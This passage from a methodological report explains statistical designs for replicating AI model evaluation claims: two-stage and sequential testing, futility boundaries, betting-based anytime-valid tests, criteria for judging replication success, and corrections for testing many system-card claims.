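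Medical researchers have long used designs that stop early for this reason. In Simon's two-stage designs for clinical trials, the trial ends after the first stage if too few patients have responded to the treatment. *StatClaim* (2026), a system that checks statistical designs by computer, searched for such designs with up to 120 participants and found all 102 that earlier tables had listed. *Exact replication* cites proposals by Lakens and by Neumann and colleagues for replications that can stop early for either success or futility. Simonsohn himself suggested a version with 3.5 times the original sample, a test halfway through and a slightly stricter threshold.

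### The false-positive rate

The project tested each continued study twice at p < 0.05, which gives a false effect two chances to reach significance. Simonsohn estimated that this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7%. Camerer and colleagues simulated the design and found a rate of 4.2%.

The two numbers probably count different errors. A two-sided test at 5% has a 2.5% chance of a false result in each direction, and only a result in the original direction counts as a replication. The second test raises the chance of a false replication from 2.5% to about 4.2%. Adding the 2.5% chance that the final test is significant in the wrong direction brings the total to just under 7%. Simonsohn agreed that the rate was acceptable for replications, because they predict a direction.

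The design keeps false replications below 5%, but makes them about 70% more common than a single test would. Marcoci and colleagues defended their use of the rule with the 4.2% figure, but called the rule informal and recommended formal sequential methods for future projects. In the AI example, requiring p < 0.029 at both tests would return the false replication rate to 2.5% and lower the power for a 4-point gain from 91% to 87%. A replicator has little reason to refuse that trade-off when people will rely on the claim.

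### What the second stage buys

A second stage is expensive, and in the project it turned only two of ten results into successes. Whether it is worth the money depends on how much it matters to miss a real effect. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* describes direct replication as a way to find both false positives and false negatives in the literature. A replication that often misses real effects can't do this, and its failures will add new errors to the record.

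The AI example allows a rough estimate of how many additional questions stage 2 requires. If 100 papers each reported an 8-point gain, but 50 of the methods did nothing and the other 50 added 4 points, stage 1 would detect about 29 of the 50 real gains. Stage 2 would detect another 17 and produce about one more false positive. It would use about 51,000 additional questions, or 3,000 for each additional real gain detected.

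Running 3,000 multiple-choice questions costs very little. If each agent task costs $10 to run on both models, 3,000 tasks cost $30,000 per gain, and a replicator might reasonably stop most capability studies after stage 1 and call the result inconclusive. The second stage is easier to justify for a method that reduces harmful behaviour, because developers may abandon the method after one published failure.

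The obvious alternative is a single, larger stage. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a later project that used one, with 90% power to detect two thirds of the original effect and samples that averaged 3.5 times the original size. For the 8-point gain, the same power target requires 729 questions, which give 68% power if the true gain is 4 points. In that case, the two-stage design uses 154 more questions on average and has 91% power.

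### Use in AI so far

No large AI replication project appears to have used this design. The nearest example is a single study, *Externalise the Memory* (2026), which compared an AI agent that looks up its past experience with one trained on it. The study preregistered two stages. If the first result was significant in the expected direction, the second stage would add another version of the agent to the comparison, not more data. Otherwise, the researchers planned to find out why. The Social Science Replication Project did the reverse, continuing to a second stage when the first result was not significant.

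*Externalise the Memory* used power calculations to decide what was worth testing. It dropped one planned comparison because the expected effect was about 1 percentage point, and with 100 trials a difference would have had to be at least 12 to 13 points to be significant. A null result was almost certain and would not have shown whether the effect existed.

Replicators need to adapt the two-stage design before using it for AI claims. The replicator should gather all 1,303 questions before starting and assign them to the two stages at random, so that stage 2 is not accidentally harder. Developers can update or withdraw a model at short notice, so the gap between the stages should be days rather than months. If the developer is about to withdraw the old model, the replicator can collect its answers to all the questions at the start and leave the stage 2 answers unscored until they are needed.

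## Stopping early without missing a real effect

A two-stage study tests some of its data twice, which raises the chance of endorsing a gain that doesn't exist. Stopping a study because its first results look poor risks missing a real gain. A replicator can calculate both risks before starting and limit each to a chosen level.

### Why a second look raises the false-positive rate

A second test at p < 0.05 gives two equally good models another chance to look different. When the tests come after half the questions and after all of them, Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, puts the total false-positive rate at 8%. Two unrelated tests would give nearly 10%, but these two share data. If f is the share of the questions answered by the first look, and each result is a gain divided by its own standard error, then

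final result = √f × (first result) + √(1 − f) × (result from the new questions).

In the earlier worked example, f was 0.44. The first 574 questions gave a result of 1.59 and the next 729 gave 2.33, for a combined result of 2.79.

The chance of a false positive rises with the number of looks. Pocock gives 14% for five looks, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred, and with unlimited looks a false positive is eventually certain. Frequent looks are tempting in AI evaluations because the answers arrive one by one. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models and checked it 200 times in each run. Standard 95% intervals for the models' ranks were wrong at one or more looks in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used to construct them.

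### Stricter thresholds

The usual repair is to make the tests stricter, so that their combined false-positive rate is 5%. Statisticians call this a group-sequential design, because the data arrive in groups. With thresholds c₁ and c₂ for the two looks, and results Z₁ and Z₂, the condition is

P(|Z₁| ≥ c₁) + P(|Z₁| < c₁ and |Z₂| ≥ c₂) = 0.05 when there is no real gain.

Many pairs of thresholds satisfy this. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at both looks. O'Brien and Fleming's rule sets c₁ = c₂/√f, which makes it hard to stop early and leaves the final test almost unchanged. The table shows both rules, with equally spaced looks, for a study that needs 90% power to detect a 4-point gain when the models disagree on about 20% of questions.

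| | One test | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the first look | none | 2.18 (p < 0.029) | 2.80 (p < 0.005) |
| Threshold at the final look | 1.96 (p < 0.05) | 2.18 (p < 0.029) | 1.98 (p < 0.048) |
| Maximum sample, relative to one test | 1 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Maximum number of questions | 1,303 | 1,434 | 1,312 |
| Average number if the true gain is 8 points | 1,303 | 720 | 677 |
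| Average number if it is 4 points | 1,303 | 1,011 | 1,109 |
| Average number if it is zero | 1,303 | 1,413 | 1,309 |

*Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of Lakens's textbook, also describes a common variant of O'Brien and Fleming's rule, with thresholds of 2.96 at the early look and 1.97 at the final one. Adding the early look increases the maximum sample by only 0.3%.

Pocock's rule is more likely than O'Brien-Fleming to stop early when the gain is smaller than reported. With a true gain of 4 points, it stops at the first look 59% of the time, compared with 31%. Its drawback is that a final p-value between 0.029 and 0.05 no longer counts as significant. Pocock's own example is a lymphoma trial with five looks, each requiring p < 0.0158. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other (p about 0.04). He called the result "interesting but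 inconclusive". A replicator who expects to need the whole sample will probably prefer O'Brien-Fleming.

Looks can come earlier or later than planned if the replicator recalculates the thresholds. The replicator does this with an alpha-spending function, which fixes how much of the 5% false-positive rate the study may use by the time any given share of the data is in. In one example from *Sequential Analysis*, a first look planned for 66 of 198 participants came after 76, and its threshold changed from p < 0.0226 to p < 0.0253. The adjustment is valid only if the results so far did not influence the timing of the look.

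Pocock also advises keeping interim results from the people running the trial, because an interesting but nonsignificant difference can change how they behave. In a replication, someone who knows that the new model is slightly behind may look harder for faults in the harness that would explain it. A replicator can follow Pocock's advice by using a script that prints only "stop" or "continue".

### The chance of success, recalculated at the first look

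Futility stopping ends a study early because a significant final result has become unlikely. At the first look, the replicator needs to estimate how likely one still is. The estimate depends on what the remaining questions will probably show, and Micheloud and Held give three formulas based on different assumptions about this. Let t be the original result and u the first-look result, each divided by its standard error, and let c be the planned final sample size divided by the original sample size.

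*Conditional power* assumes that the original estimate is exactly right:

Φ( √(c(1 − f)) · t + √(f/(1 − f)) · u − 1.96/√(1 − f) ).

*Informed predictive power* assumes that the original estimate is unbiased but imprecise. It combines the original result with the first-look result and averages over the gains that the two together make plausible:

Φ( √(c(1 − f)/((1 + c)(1 + cf))) · t + √(f(1 + c)/((1 − f)(1 + cf))) · u − 1.96 · √((1 + cf)/((1 + c)(1 − f))) ).

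*Predictive power* ignores the original study and averages over the gains that the replication's own data make plausible:

Φ( u/√(1 − f) − 1.96 · √(f/(1 − f)) ).

The last formula follows from the equation for the final result. If the first-look data are the only evidence, the final result has a mean of u/√f and a standard deviation of √((1 − f)/f). The formula gives the chance that it exceeds 1.96.

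In the worked example, the original gain was 8 points on 500 questions (t = 4.07), and the first 574 questions of the replication showed a gain of 3.0 points (u = 1.59). Conditional power is above 99.9%, informed predictive power is 94% and predictive power is 65%. If the new model had scored 2 points worse than the old one at the first look, these figures would be 91%, 7% and less than 0.1% respectively. Conditional power is almost useless for deciding when to give up because it stays high even when the new model scores worse than the old one. Informed predictive power is more sensible, though the replicator should still multiply t by the retained share to allow for the winner's curse.

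Predictive power still can't exceed 1 − p/2, but p now comes from the first look. If p is 0.5 at that look, predictive power is at most 75%.

### The ten social science studies that continued

Micheloud and Held applied all three formulas to the ten studies that the Social Science Replication Project continued after its first stage.

| Study | Effect at stage 1 (p-value) | Conditional power | Informed predictive power | Predictive power | Replicated in the end? |
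|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyc | 0.15 (0.09) | 100% | 85% | 71% | Yes |
| Duncan | 0.18 (0.29) | 100% | 75% | 43% | Yes |
| Ackerman | 0.14 (0.02) | 100% | 95% | 90% | No |
| Sparrow | 0.11 (0.27) | 99.7% | 74% | 40% | No |
| Rand | 0.03 (0.37) | 99.8% | 52% | 27% | No |
| Ramirez | −0.08 (0.72) | 100% | 61% | 4% | No |
| Lee | −0.07 (0.45) | 98% | 3% | 0.4% | No |
| Gervais | −0.05 (0.41) | 98% | 2% | 0.3% | No |
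| Kidd | −0.07 (0.27) | 99% | 2% | 0.1% | No |
| Shah | −0.09 (0.15) | 87% | 0.1% | 0.0% | No |

Conditional power would not have stopped any of the studies at any reasonable boundary. Five of them had effects in the wrong direction, and it still gave each at least an 87% chance of success. Informed predictive power with a boundary anywhere from 10% to 30% would have stopped four of the eight failures and neither of the two successes. It would not have stopped Ramirez, even though the effect had reversed, because the original result, with a p-value of 0.000008, outweighed the new data.

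The 30% boundary on predictive power from the previous section does better, stopping six failures and neither success. The second samples for those six averaged 4.7 times the original sample, so stopping early would have avoided a lot of sampling. Raising the boundary to 50% would also have stopped Sparrow, another failure, but it would have wrongly stopped Duncan, one of the two successes.

Micheloud and Held conclude that 30% "proved to be reasonable" in this project. But they chose it knowing the outcomes, and Rand, at 27%, falls only just below it. Sparrow, a failure at 40%, is so close to Duncan, a success at 43%, that no boundary could reliably separate such studies. Any boundary between 5% and 25% would have stopped the same five failures and been well below both successes.

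### What a futility rule costs in missed gains

A calculation can show how often a boundary stops a study that would have succeeded. The table shows the effect of adding predictive-power boundaries to the two-stage design with 574 and 1,303 questions, which tests at p < 0.05 at both stages.

| Boundary on predictive power | Stop if the gain after 574 questions is below | Power if the true gain is 4 points | Average number of questions if there is no gain |
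|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 91% | 1,285 |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 90% | 823 |
| 30% | 1.7 points | 85% | 688 |
| 50% | 2.4 points | 78% | 626 |

The 10% boundary seems to be the best trade-off, because it saves more than a third of the questions when the new method has no effect and misses a real 4-point gain in only about one more study in a hundred. The 30% boundary saves another 135 questions but loses five more percentage points of power. When the true gain is 4 points, the 30% boundary stops 11% of studies, and more than half of those would have reached significance if they had continued.

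Under a *beta-spending* rule, the replicator first decides how often the study may miss a gain of a stated size, then divides that allowance between the looks. Suppose the study may miss a 4-point gain 10% of the time, and the first look may account for 3 of those 10 percentage points. When the true gain is 4 points, the estimate after 574 questions falls below about 0.5 points in 3% of studies, so 0.5 points becomes the futility boundary. The final test misses the gain in another 7% of studies, for a total of 10%.

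This example needs no extra questions because the uncorrected tests start with slightly more than 90% power. With Pocock's thresholds, the replicator would have to enlarge the sample to stay within the same allowance. *Sequential Analysis* warns that adding a futility rule always has a downside if the gain is real, so the choice depends partly on how likely the replicator thinks it is that there is no gain.

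Beta spending also makes a negative result easier to interpret. If a study has at most a 10% chance of missing a 4-point gain, it has at most a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the gain is smaller than 4 points. If the stopping boundary is based only on predictive power, researchers have to calculate that chance separately.

A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. With a non-binding rule, the replicator can ignore a signal to stop without raising the false-positive rate, because they calculated the success thresholds as though the rule did not exist. *Sequential Analysis* recommends non-binding rules. They suit safety claims, where the replicator may want to continue because dismissing a real improvement would be harmful.

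### Betting against the claim that nothing improved

Group-sequential designs limit how many times the replicator checks the data or control when those checks happen. An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-positive rate no matter how often the replicator checks or why they stop. Many such tests work like a betting game, and Khosravi and Huo use a simple one.

A gambler starts with $1 and, on each question, bets a fixed fraction of their current capital that the new model will beat the old one. If the fraction is 20%, the capital grows by 20% when only the new model is right and shrinks by 20% when only the old one is. It stays the same when both are right or both are wrong. The replicator declares the gain real if the capital ever reaches $40.

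If the models are equally good, every bet is fair, so no stopping rule can raise the gambler's average final capital above $1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $40. If that happened in more than one in 40 games, the average would exceed $1, because capital can never be negative. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 1/40, or 2.5%, even if the replicator checks the results after every question. This is Ville's inequality. In general, to keep the false-positive rate at or below α, the capital must reach $1/α.

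In the worked example, only the new model was right on 153 of the 1,303 questions, and only the old one on 108. A gambler staking 20% would end with

1.2¹⁵³ × 0.8¹⁰⁸ ≈ $44.

After the first 574 questions, the capital would have been just $3.

The capital grows fastest when the stake equals the true gain divided by the share of questions on which the models disagree. For a 4-point gain and 20% disagreement, the best stake is 20%. A gambler who believed the reported 8-point gain would stake 40%, and the same answers would turn their $1 into 2.5 cents. Even though the gain is real, bets sized for an exaggerated gain lose too much on each wrong answer. If the true gain is 4 points, the chance of reaching $40 within 1,303 questions is about 80% with the 20% stake and a little over half with the 40% stake.

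Khosravi and Huo average the capital of five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%, to avoid relying on one guess. The choice of stakes affects how fast the evidence grows, but not the false-positive rate. On a fixed benchmark, the replicator has to randomize the question order before starting.

### A test with 44% power, and a remedy

Allowing a test to stop at any time reduces its power. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) simulated a problem in which an ordinary test with 500 observations had 90% power. A representative betting-based anytime-valid test, called an e-process, had 44% power even with 10 more observations. They report that such tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the power of an ordinary test.

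How much power an anytime-valid test loses depends on its bets. In the same problem, a betting test aimed at exactly the true effect would have about 80% power. That is a best case, because nobody knows the true effect in advance, but it shows that not every anytime-valid test is limited to 44%.

Holmes and Walker's remedy keeps the ordinary test and predicts its outcome. At any point, the replicator assumes that the models are equally good on all the remaining questions, and calculates the chance that the final test would still be significant. If this chance is at least 95%, the study stops and counts as a success. For a test with N questions in total and a final threshold of z, the chance after n questions is

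Q = 1 − Φ( (z√N − S)/√(N − n) ),

where S is the new model's lead so far, divided by the standard deviation of the score difference on a single question. To pay for the extra chances to stop, the replicator makes the final test slightly stricter, using 95% of the usual false-positive rate.

With 1,303 questions and 20% disagreement, the new model would need a lead of 52 questions to stop after 574, 45 to stop after 1,000, and 32 at the end. The early requirement is high because the lead must still be large enough after hundreds more questions, on which the new model is assumed to have no advantage.

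In the simulated problem, this test had 91% power with a maximum sample 2% larger than the ordinary test's. When the effect was real, it used 20% to 25% fewer observations on average. But its maximum sample size must be fixed in advance, whereas a replicator using a betting test who runs out of questions can write more and continue with the same capital.

### Measured savings on AI benchmarks

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results from 206 models that interpret images and text. They first checked the results after 600 questions, then after every 100 more, up to a full set of about 14,400. They needed only 20% of the questions to estimate a model's score to within 2.5 points, and about half to estimate it to within 1.5 points.

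They also compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used all of them. The method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to twelve times as many questions.

These savings are also measured against a very large benchmark. A replicator who has already calculated that 1,303 questions are enough has fewer unnecessary questions to cut. An experiment by Arviv and colleagues is a closer guide. They checked whether one of the top 15 models beat another by at least 2 points, stopping early if that was confirmed or had become unlikely, and used 63% of the questions on average.

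Khosravi and Huo found larger reductions in the answers needed for a different question. Using stored results from 395 language models, they needed 6.2% of the answers in a full evaluation to determine whether each model was in the top three on MMLU. Most of the models were far from the top three, so the method could rule them out quickly. When only the top twenty models were compared, it needed 31% of the answers. Close comparisons remained slow. Halfway through WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the method had confirmed only 2% of the real differences among the top twenty.

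Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to save more by choosing the most informative questions as the test proceeded. They used older models' results to predict which questions those would be, but found that picking questions at random sometimes worked better. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, shows that keeping a separate guarantee for each of several equal categories multiplies the required sample by roughly the number of categories. If the claim is about overall accuracy, the replicator should therefore test overall accuracy and treat results by subject as descriptive.

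### Correcting the estimate after an early stop

Studies that stop early for success tend to overestimate the effect (the winner's curse), and the overestimate can be large. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of a course book on clinical trials, simulates trials of a treatment with a true effect of 0.35, with up to ten looks at the data in each trial. The average estimate was 0.53 in the trials that reached significance and 0.23 in the others. The average over all the trials was 0.45, which was also too high.

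The problem is milder in the two-stage design. When the true gain is 4 points, the early successes average 5.3 points and the studies that continue average 3.2. The simple average of all the studies is 4.4 points, but weighting each study by its number of questions gives an average of exactly 4.0, because the inflated estimates come from the smaller samples. *Sequential Analysis* therefore recommends always reporting the uncorrected estimate, so that later researchers can combine studies correctly, and adding a corrected one where possible.

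One way to correct the gain reported by a single study that stopped at the first look is to find the true gain at which such studies would, on average, report that figure. This method reduces an observed gain of 5.3 points to 4.0, and one of 5 points to 3.3. It is unreliable near the significance threshold, where it would turn an observed gain of 4 points into an implausible loss of about 5.

The p-value and confidence interval also need correcting. The usual method treats stopping at an earlier look as stronger evidence than stopping at a later one, whatever the size of the estimate. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, a study that reached its second look had an ordinary p-value of 0.048 and a corrected one of 0.067. Software offers these corrections for only a few common tests, and, according to the course book, researchers rarely use them.

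In AI replications, a simpler solution is often to ask the remaining questions. The 729 questions left unused after an early success did not affect the decision to stop, so they give an unbiased estimate of the gain, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the replicator always finishes the set, as suggested in the previous section for anyone who needs an accurate estimate, the result from all 1,303 questions is also unbiased, and it is more precise.

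### Choosing between two looks and continuous checking

If the true gain is the one the replicator planned for, checking continuously saves little more than checking twice. A two-look Pocock design uses 22% fewer questions on average than a single test, and Holmes and Walker's continuous test uses 20% to 25% fewer.

The betting test has a larger advantage when the gain is bigger than planned. If the true gain is the full 8 points, a gambler staking 20% reaches $40 after about 310 questions on average, whereas O'Brien and Fleming's rule can't stop before question 656. But if the true gain is only 4 points, the betting test has about 80% power within 1,303 questions, compared with 90% for the two-look designs. A replicator who uses it to save money on accurate claims will therefore miss about twice as many gains that are real but exaggerated.

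The replicator should use two looks if they can fix the maximum number of questions and the time of the first look in advance, which is usually possible when a model answers questions in batches. O'Brien-Fleming thresholds with a non-binding 10% futility boundary are a reasonable default. Continuous checking is better when the replicator can't control the schedule, for instance because each agent task takes days and costs hundreds of dollars, or because the developer may withdraw the old model at any time. If the maximum is fixed, Holmes and Walker's test then loses the least power. Otherwise, the replicator needs a betting test, with the stake set for the smallest gain that matters rather than the gain the developer reported.

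## Deciding whether the result replicated

Suppose a developer reported a gain of 8 points with a standard error of 2, and a replication with new questions finds a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1.2. (In the two-stage example, 500 and 1,303 questions give roughly these standard errors.) The new model is ahead again, but by less than half as much. Researchers use several criteria to decide whether a replication succeeded, and these lead to different conclusions here.

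### One result, six answers

| Criterion for success | Invented case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction | 2.5 standard errors above zero, p = 0.012 | Success |
| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% interval | 8 is outside 0.6 to 5.4 | Failure |
| New estimate inside the 95% prediction interval | 3 is outside 3.4 to 12.6 | Failure |
| Pooled estimate significant | 4.3 points, p = 0.00003 | Success |
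| Sceptical p-value below 0.025 (nominal level) | 0.03 | Failure |
| Sceptical p-value below 0.062 (golden level) | 0.03 | Success |

The significance criterion ignores the size of the reported gain. With enough questions, a true gain of a tenth of a point would pass.

Checking whether the original estimate lies in the new interval has the opposite fault, because it treats the reported 8 points as exact. Even if both tests measured the same true gain, the original estimate would fall outside the new interval 31% of the time. This would happen more often with a larger replication, because its interval would be narrower.

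A prediction interval allows for chance in both studies. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, describe it as the range of results to expect from a replication if only sampling error separates it from the original. Here it is

8 ± 1.96 × √(2² + 1.2²), or 3.4 to 12.6.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* points out that this criterion is easier to meet when the original estimate is imprecise. If the original standard error had been 4 points, the interval would run from −0.2 to 16.2, and a replication that found no gain would still meet the criterion.

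Pooled analysis averages the two estimates, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. In the invented case, a replication that found a gain of exactly zero would still count as a success, because the pooled gain would be 2.1 points with p = 0.04. Pooling can also hide disagreement. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of studies. One pair found effects of 1.0 and −0.11 and the other found 0.79 and 0.39, yet the probability that the shared effect exceeded a small threshold was almost the same, at 81% and 80%.

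To compute the *sceptical p-value*, the analyst imagines a sceptic who expects gains near zero and is just confident enough that the original result fails to persuade them. For the 8-point gain, this sceptic expects true gains to be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the sceptic were right, a replication would find a gain of 3 points or more about 3.4% of the time. This is above the nominal 2.5% level, so the replication doesn't refute the sceptic.

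The sceptical p-value is the lowest level at which the replication would succeed. With z_o and z_r for the original and new results in standard errors, and c for the original variance divided by the new one, the analyst solves

(z_o²/z_S² − 1)(z_r²/z_S² − 1) = c

for z_S and converts it to a one-sided p-value. In the example z_o = 4, z_r = 2.5 and c = 2.78, which gives z_S = 1.87 and a p-value of 0.03.

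Held, Micheloud and Pawel (2020), in *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size*, consider the nominal level too strict and recommend the golden level of 0.062. At that level, an original result that was only just significant can replicate only if the new effect is larger than the old one. Pyc, one of the two second-stage successes in the Social Science Replication Project, fails this test with a sceptical p-value of 0.11, because a weak original effect shrank by more than half. The 8-point gain had stronger support, so a new estimate of 2.3 points would be enough, but a replication that found less than 1.3 points would fail, however large the study. Micheloud, Balabdaoui and Held (2022), in *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value*, adjust the level further so that, if neither study has a real effect, false successes are exactly as rare as under the rule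 that both studies must be significant.

### Thirteen criteria in the SCORE data

The SCORE programme applied thirteen criteria to its replications, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Pooled analysis gave the highest rate, as expected, because it counts the original evidence again and every original result was positive. The lowest rate came from requiring the original estimate to lie in the replication's interval. Under criteria that compare effect sizes, a replication can also fail because its effect is larger than the original.

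The researchers' own judgments of success almost always agreed with the significance criterion (a correlation of 0.98). Results varied between criteria partly because the team could apply some of them to only about two thirds of the papers.

In other fields, too, whether a result counted as replicated has depended on the criterion. Alongi and colleagues note that four criteria gave success rates from 61.1% to 83.3% for the same 18 economics experiments. In the cancer biology project, 13 of 97 positive effects passed all five criteria, 21 failed all five, and the other 63 passed some and failed others.

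Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 measures in use or proposed and concluded that each addresses a different question. AI research appears to have no agreed criterion for deciding whether a result replicated. In a neighbouring field, *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) found little explicit discussion of how to judge replications.

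### Four verdicts instead of two

"Success" and "failure" are too coarse for the invented case, where the gain seems to be real but smaller than reported. Four verdicts cover most of what a reader wants to know. They require the replicator to decide on the smallest gain that matters before collecting data. Suppose it is 3 points, as in the earlier example of customers deciding whether to switch models.

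| Verdict | Test | Estimates that qualify, with a standard error of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed at about the reported size | 90% interval entirely above half the reported gain, and estimate not significantly below the reported gain | Above 6.0 points |
| Real but smaller | Significantly above zero and significantly below the reported gain | 2.4 to 3.4 points |
| Too small to matter | 90% interval entirely below the smallest gain that matters | Below 1.0 point |
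| Inconclusive | None of the above | 1.0 to 2.4 points, and 3.4 to 6.0 points |

In this hypothetical example, the 3-point gain is significantly greater than zero (p = 0.012) and significantly smaller than the reported 8 points (p = 0.03). It is still unclear whether the gain is large enough to matter.

We call a result *confirmed at about the reported size* if there is evidence that more than half of the reported gain is real. *Replication Studies* suggests counting a finding as replicated if the new effect is significant and does not differ significantly from the original. When the original estimate is imprecise, a much smaller effect can pass that test. Here, a new estimate of 3.5 points would pass, although it is only 44% of the reported gain. Setting the threshold at half is a judgement, and a stricter threshold would need more questions. If the true gain is 8 points, the replication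 has a 95% chance of meeting our criterion, but if it is 6 points, the chance is only 51%.

*Too small to matter.* A nonsignificant result doesn't justify this verdict, because the study may simply have been too small. The replicator needs an *equivalence test*, which reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gain is at least 3 points, and the replicator rejects that assumption if

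estimate + 1.645 × standard error < 3.

The full version also tests whether the new model could be worse by 3 points or more. A result passes both tests exactly when its 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. An estimate of 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.5, would pass. A replicator who finds a significant loss should report it as a loss. This is a real possibility, since 9.7% of papers in SCORE had significant results in the opposite direction.

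Equivalence tests need large samples too. If the true gain is zero, a test with a standard error of 1.2 points has an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 3 points, but only a 51% chance of ruling out a gain of 2.

When a result is statistically significant but too small to matter, the judgment that it is too small should take precedence. *Replication Studies* describes an experiment on hostility whose original effect was 3.01 standard deviations. A replication across many laboratories found an effect of 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.12. The replicators concluded that the effect, though significant, was too small to study, because detecting it reliably would take 4,362 people per group.

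The smallest gain that matters has to be fixed in advance because the verdict can depend on it. The 90% interval for the invented gain ends just below 5 points, so a critic who chose the threshold afterwards could set it at 5 and dismiss the gain as too small. Replicators could ask the AI developer for a threshold beforehand. In another replication described in *Replication Studies*, the original researchers said in advance that an effect of 50 milliseconds or less would be negligible, and the replicators then ruled out anything larger.

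The table has two inconclusive ranges, and the report should specify which applies. An estimate of 2 points doesn't establish whether there is any gain, while an estimate of 5 points shows a gain but not whether it is close to the reported size. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends giving the interval and saying that it includes values that could matter, instead of writing that there was no effect.

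The same care applies when the original claim is that nothing changed, for example that a new model is no more willing to give dangerous help than the old one. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises projects that counted two nonsignificant results as a successful replication. Anyone can get two nonsignificant results by making both studies small enough. To support a claim of no change, both the original study and the replication need an equivalence test.

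Any set of verdicts has arbitrary cutoffs. An estimate of 2.3 points is "inconclusive" and one of 2.4 is "real but smaller", although the evidence is nearly identical. Alongi and colleagues would instead report the probability that the effect exceeds a threshold that matters. If we use only the replication data and treat all gains as equally plausible beforehand, the gain in the invented example has a 99% chance of being above zero, a 50% chance of being above 3 points and a 20% chance of being above 4. Publishing the estimate and standard error beside the verdict lets readers calculate the probability for their own threshold.

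### Showing that a developer overstated a gain

The verdict "real but smaller" depends on comparing two uncertain estimates. *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* (Hedges and Schauer, 2019) shows why such comparisons are often inconclusive. The difference between two studies' estimates, like the difference between two models' scores, has a larger standard error than either estimate alone. The test for a difference therefore has less power than the original study had to detect its effect.

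Suppose the original effect was real, the replication's true effect is zero, and both studies are the same size. If the original had 80% power, the test has a 51% chance of showing that the studies differ. That chance rises to 63% if the original had 90% power, and reaches 80% only if it had 98% power.

Smaller discrepancies are even harder to detect. If the true effect in the replication is half that in the original study, and the original had 80% power, even an infinitely large replication has only a 29% chance of detecting the difference, because the original estimate still has sampling error. Running several replications doesn't help, since comparing the original with their average is like comparing it with one large replication.

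The invented example is more favorable than most because its original test, with a standard error of 2 points, has 98% power to detect a true gain of 8 points. But if the true gain on new questions is 4 points, the replication has only a 40% chance of showing that the gain is smaller than reported. Even with unlimited new questions, the chance would be 52%.

A nonsignificant difference between the two results therefore doesn't confirm the developer's result. A critic also can't conclude that the results differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. If a developer reports 4.5 points with a standard error of 2 (p = 0.02) and a replication finds 2 points with a standard error of 1.2 (p = 0.10), the two results are compatible (p = 0.28 for the difference).

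A significant difference between the reported and replicated results shows only that something other than chance in two unbiased tests contributed to it. If the developer picked the best of ten checkpoints, that could have added about 3 points to the reported 8, and the remaining 5 would not differ significantly from the replication's 3. The published figure would then be too high, but the developer need not have misreported anything. The new questions may also measure a slightly different skill.

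van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reached a similar conclusion about the SCORE data. With sample sizes typical of that project, none of the criteria they examined could reliably settle whether a claim had replicated. They recommend estimating the effect from both studies while correcting for selection in the original. Their combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals.

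AI replicators, unlike psychologists, can ask the same models the same questions again. If the accusation is that the developer's figure is wrong for its own test, doing so removes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In the earlier example where two thirds of the variance came from the models' answers, five answers per question from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point overstatement on the original 500 questions, twice the chance in the replication with new questions. A critic should therefore re-run the original test before accusing a developer of overstatement.

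### Many claims from one system card

A system card can report dozens of gains. To judge the card as a whole, a replicator who can test only 20 should list every comparison in it, including those in appendices, and draw 20 at random, perhaps separately for capability and safety. SCORE drew its claims at random for this reason, although feasibility then affected which ones the teams could replicate. Testing only the headline results would probably make the card look worse than it is, since the largest gains are the most likely to be inflated. Headline gains may still be worth testing because people rely on them, but the replicator should report those results separately.

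Even if a card is accurate, some of its gains will probably fail to replicate. If all 20 gains are real and each test has 90% power, two will fail on average, and the chance that all 20 succeed is only 12%. If none of the gains is real and the tests are independent, each with a 2.5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one gain appears to replicate is 40%. Twenty tests for overstatement at the same rate likewise have up to a 40% chance of wrongly finding at least one overstated gain in a card that is entirely correct.

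Which correction to use depends on what the replicator wants to claim.

- **"These particular gains are real."** Holm's method limits the chance of even one false endorsement. The replicator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.025/20, the next with 0.025/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. To keep 90% power at the strictest of these thresholds, a test needs about 76% more questions.
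- **"Most of the gains on this list are real."** The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false endorsements among the gains endorsed. It is less strict and suits a first screening of capability claims.
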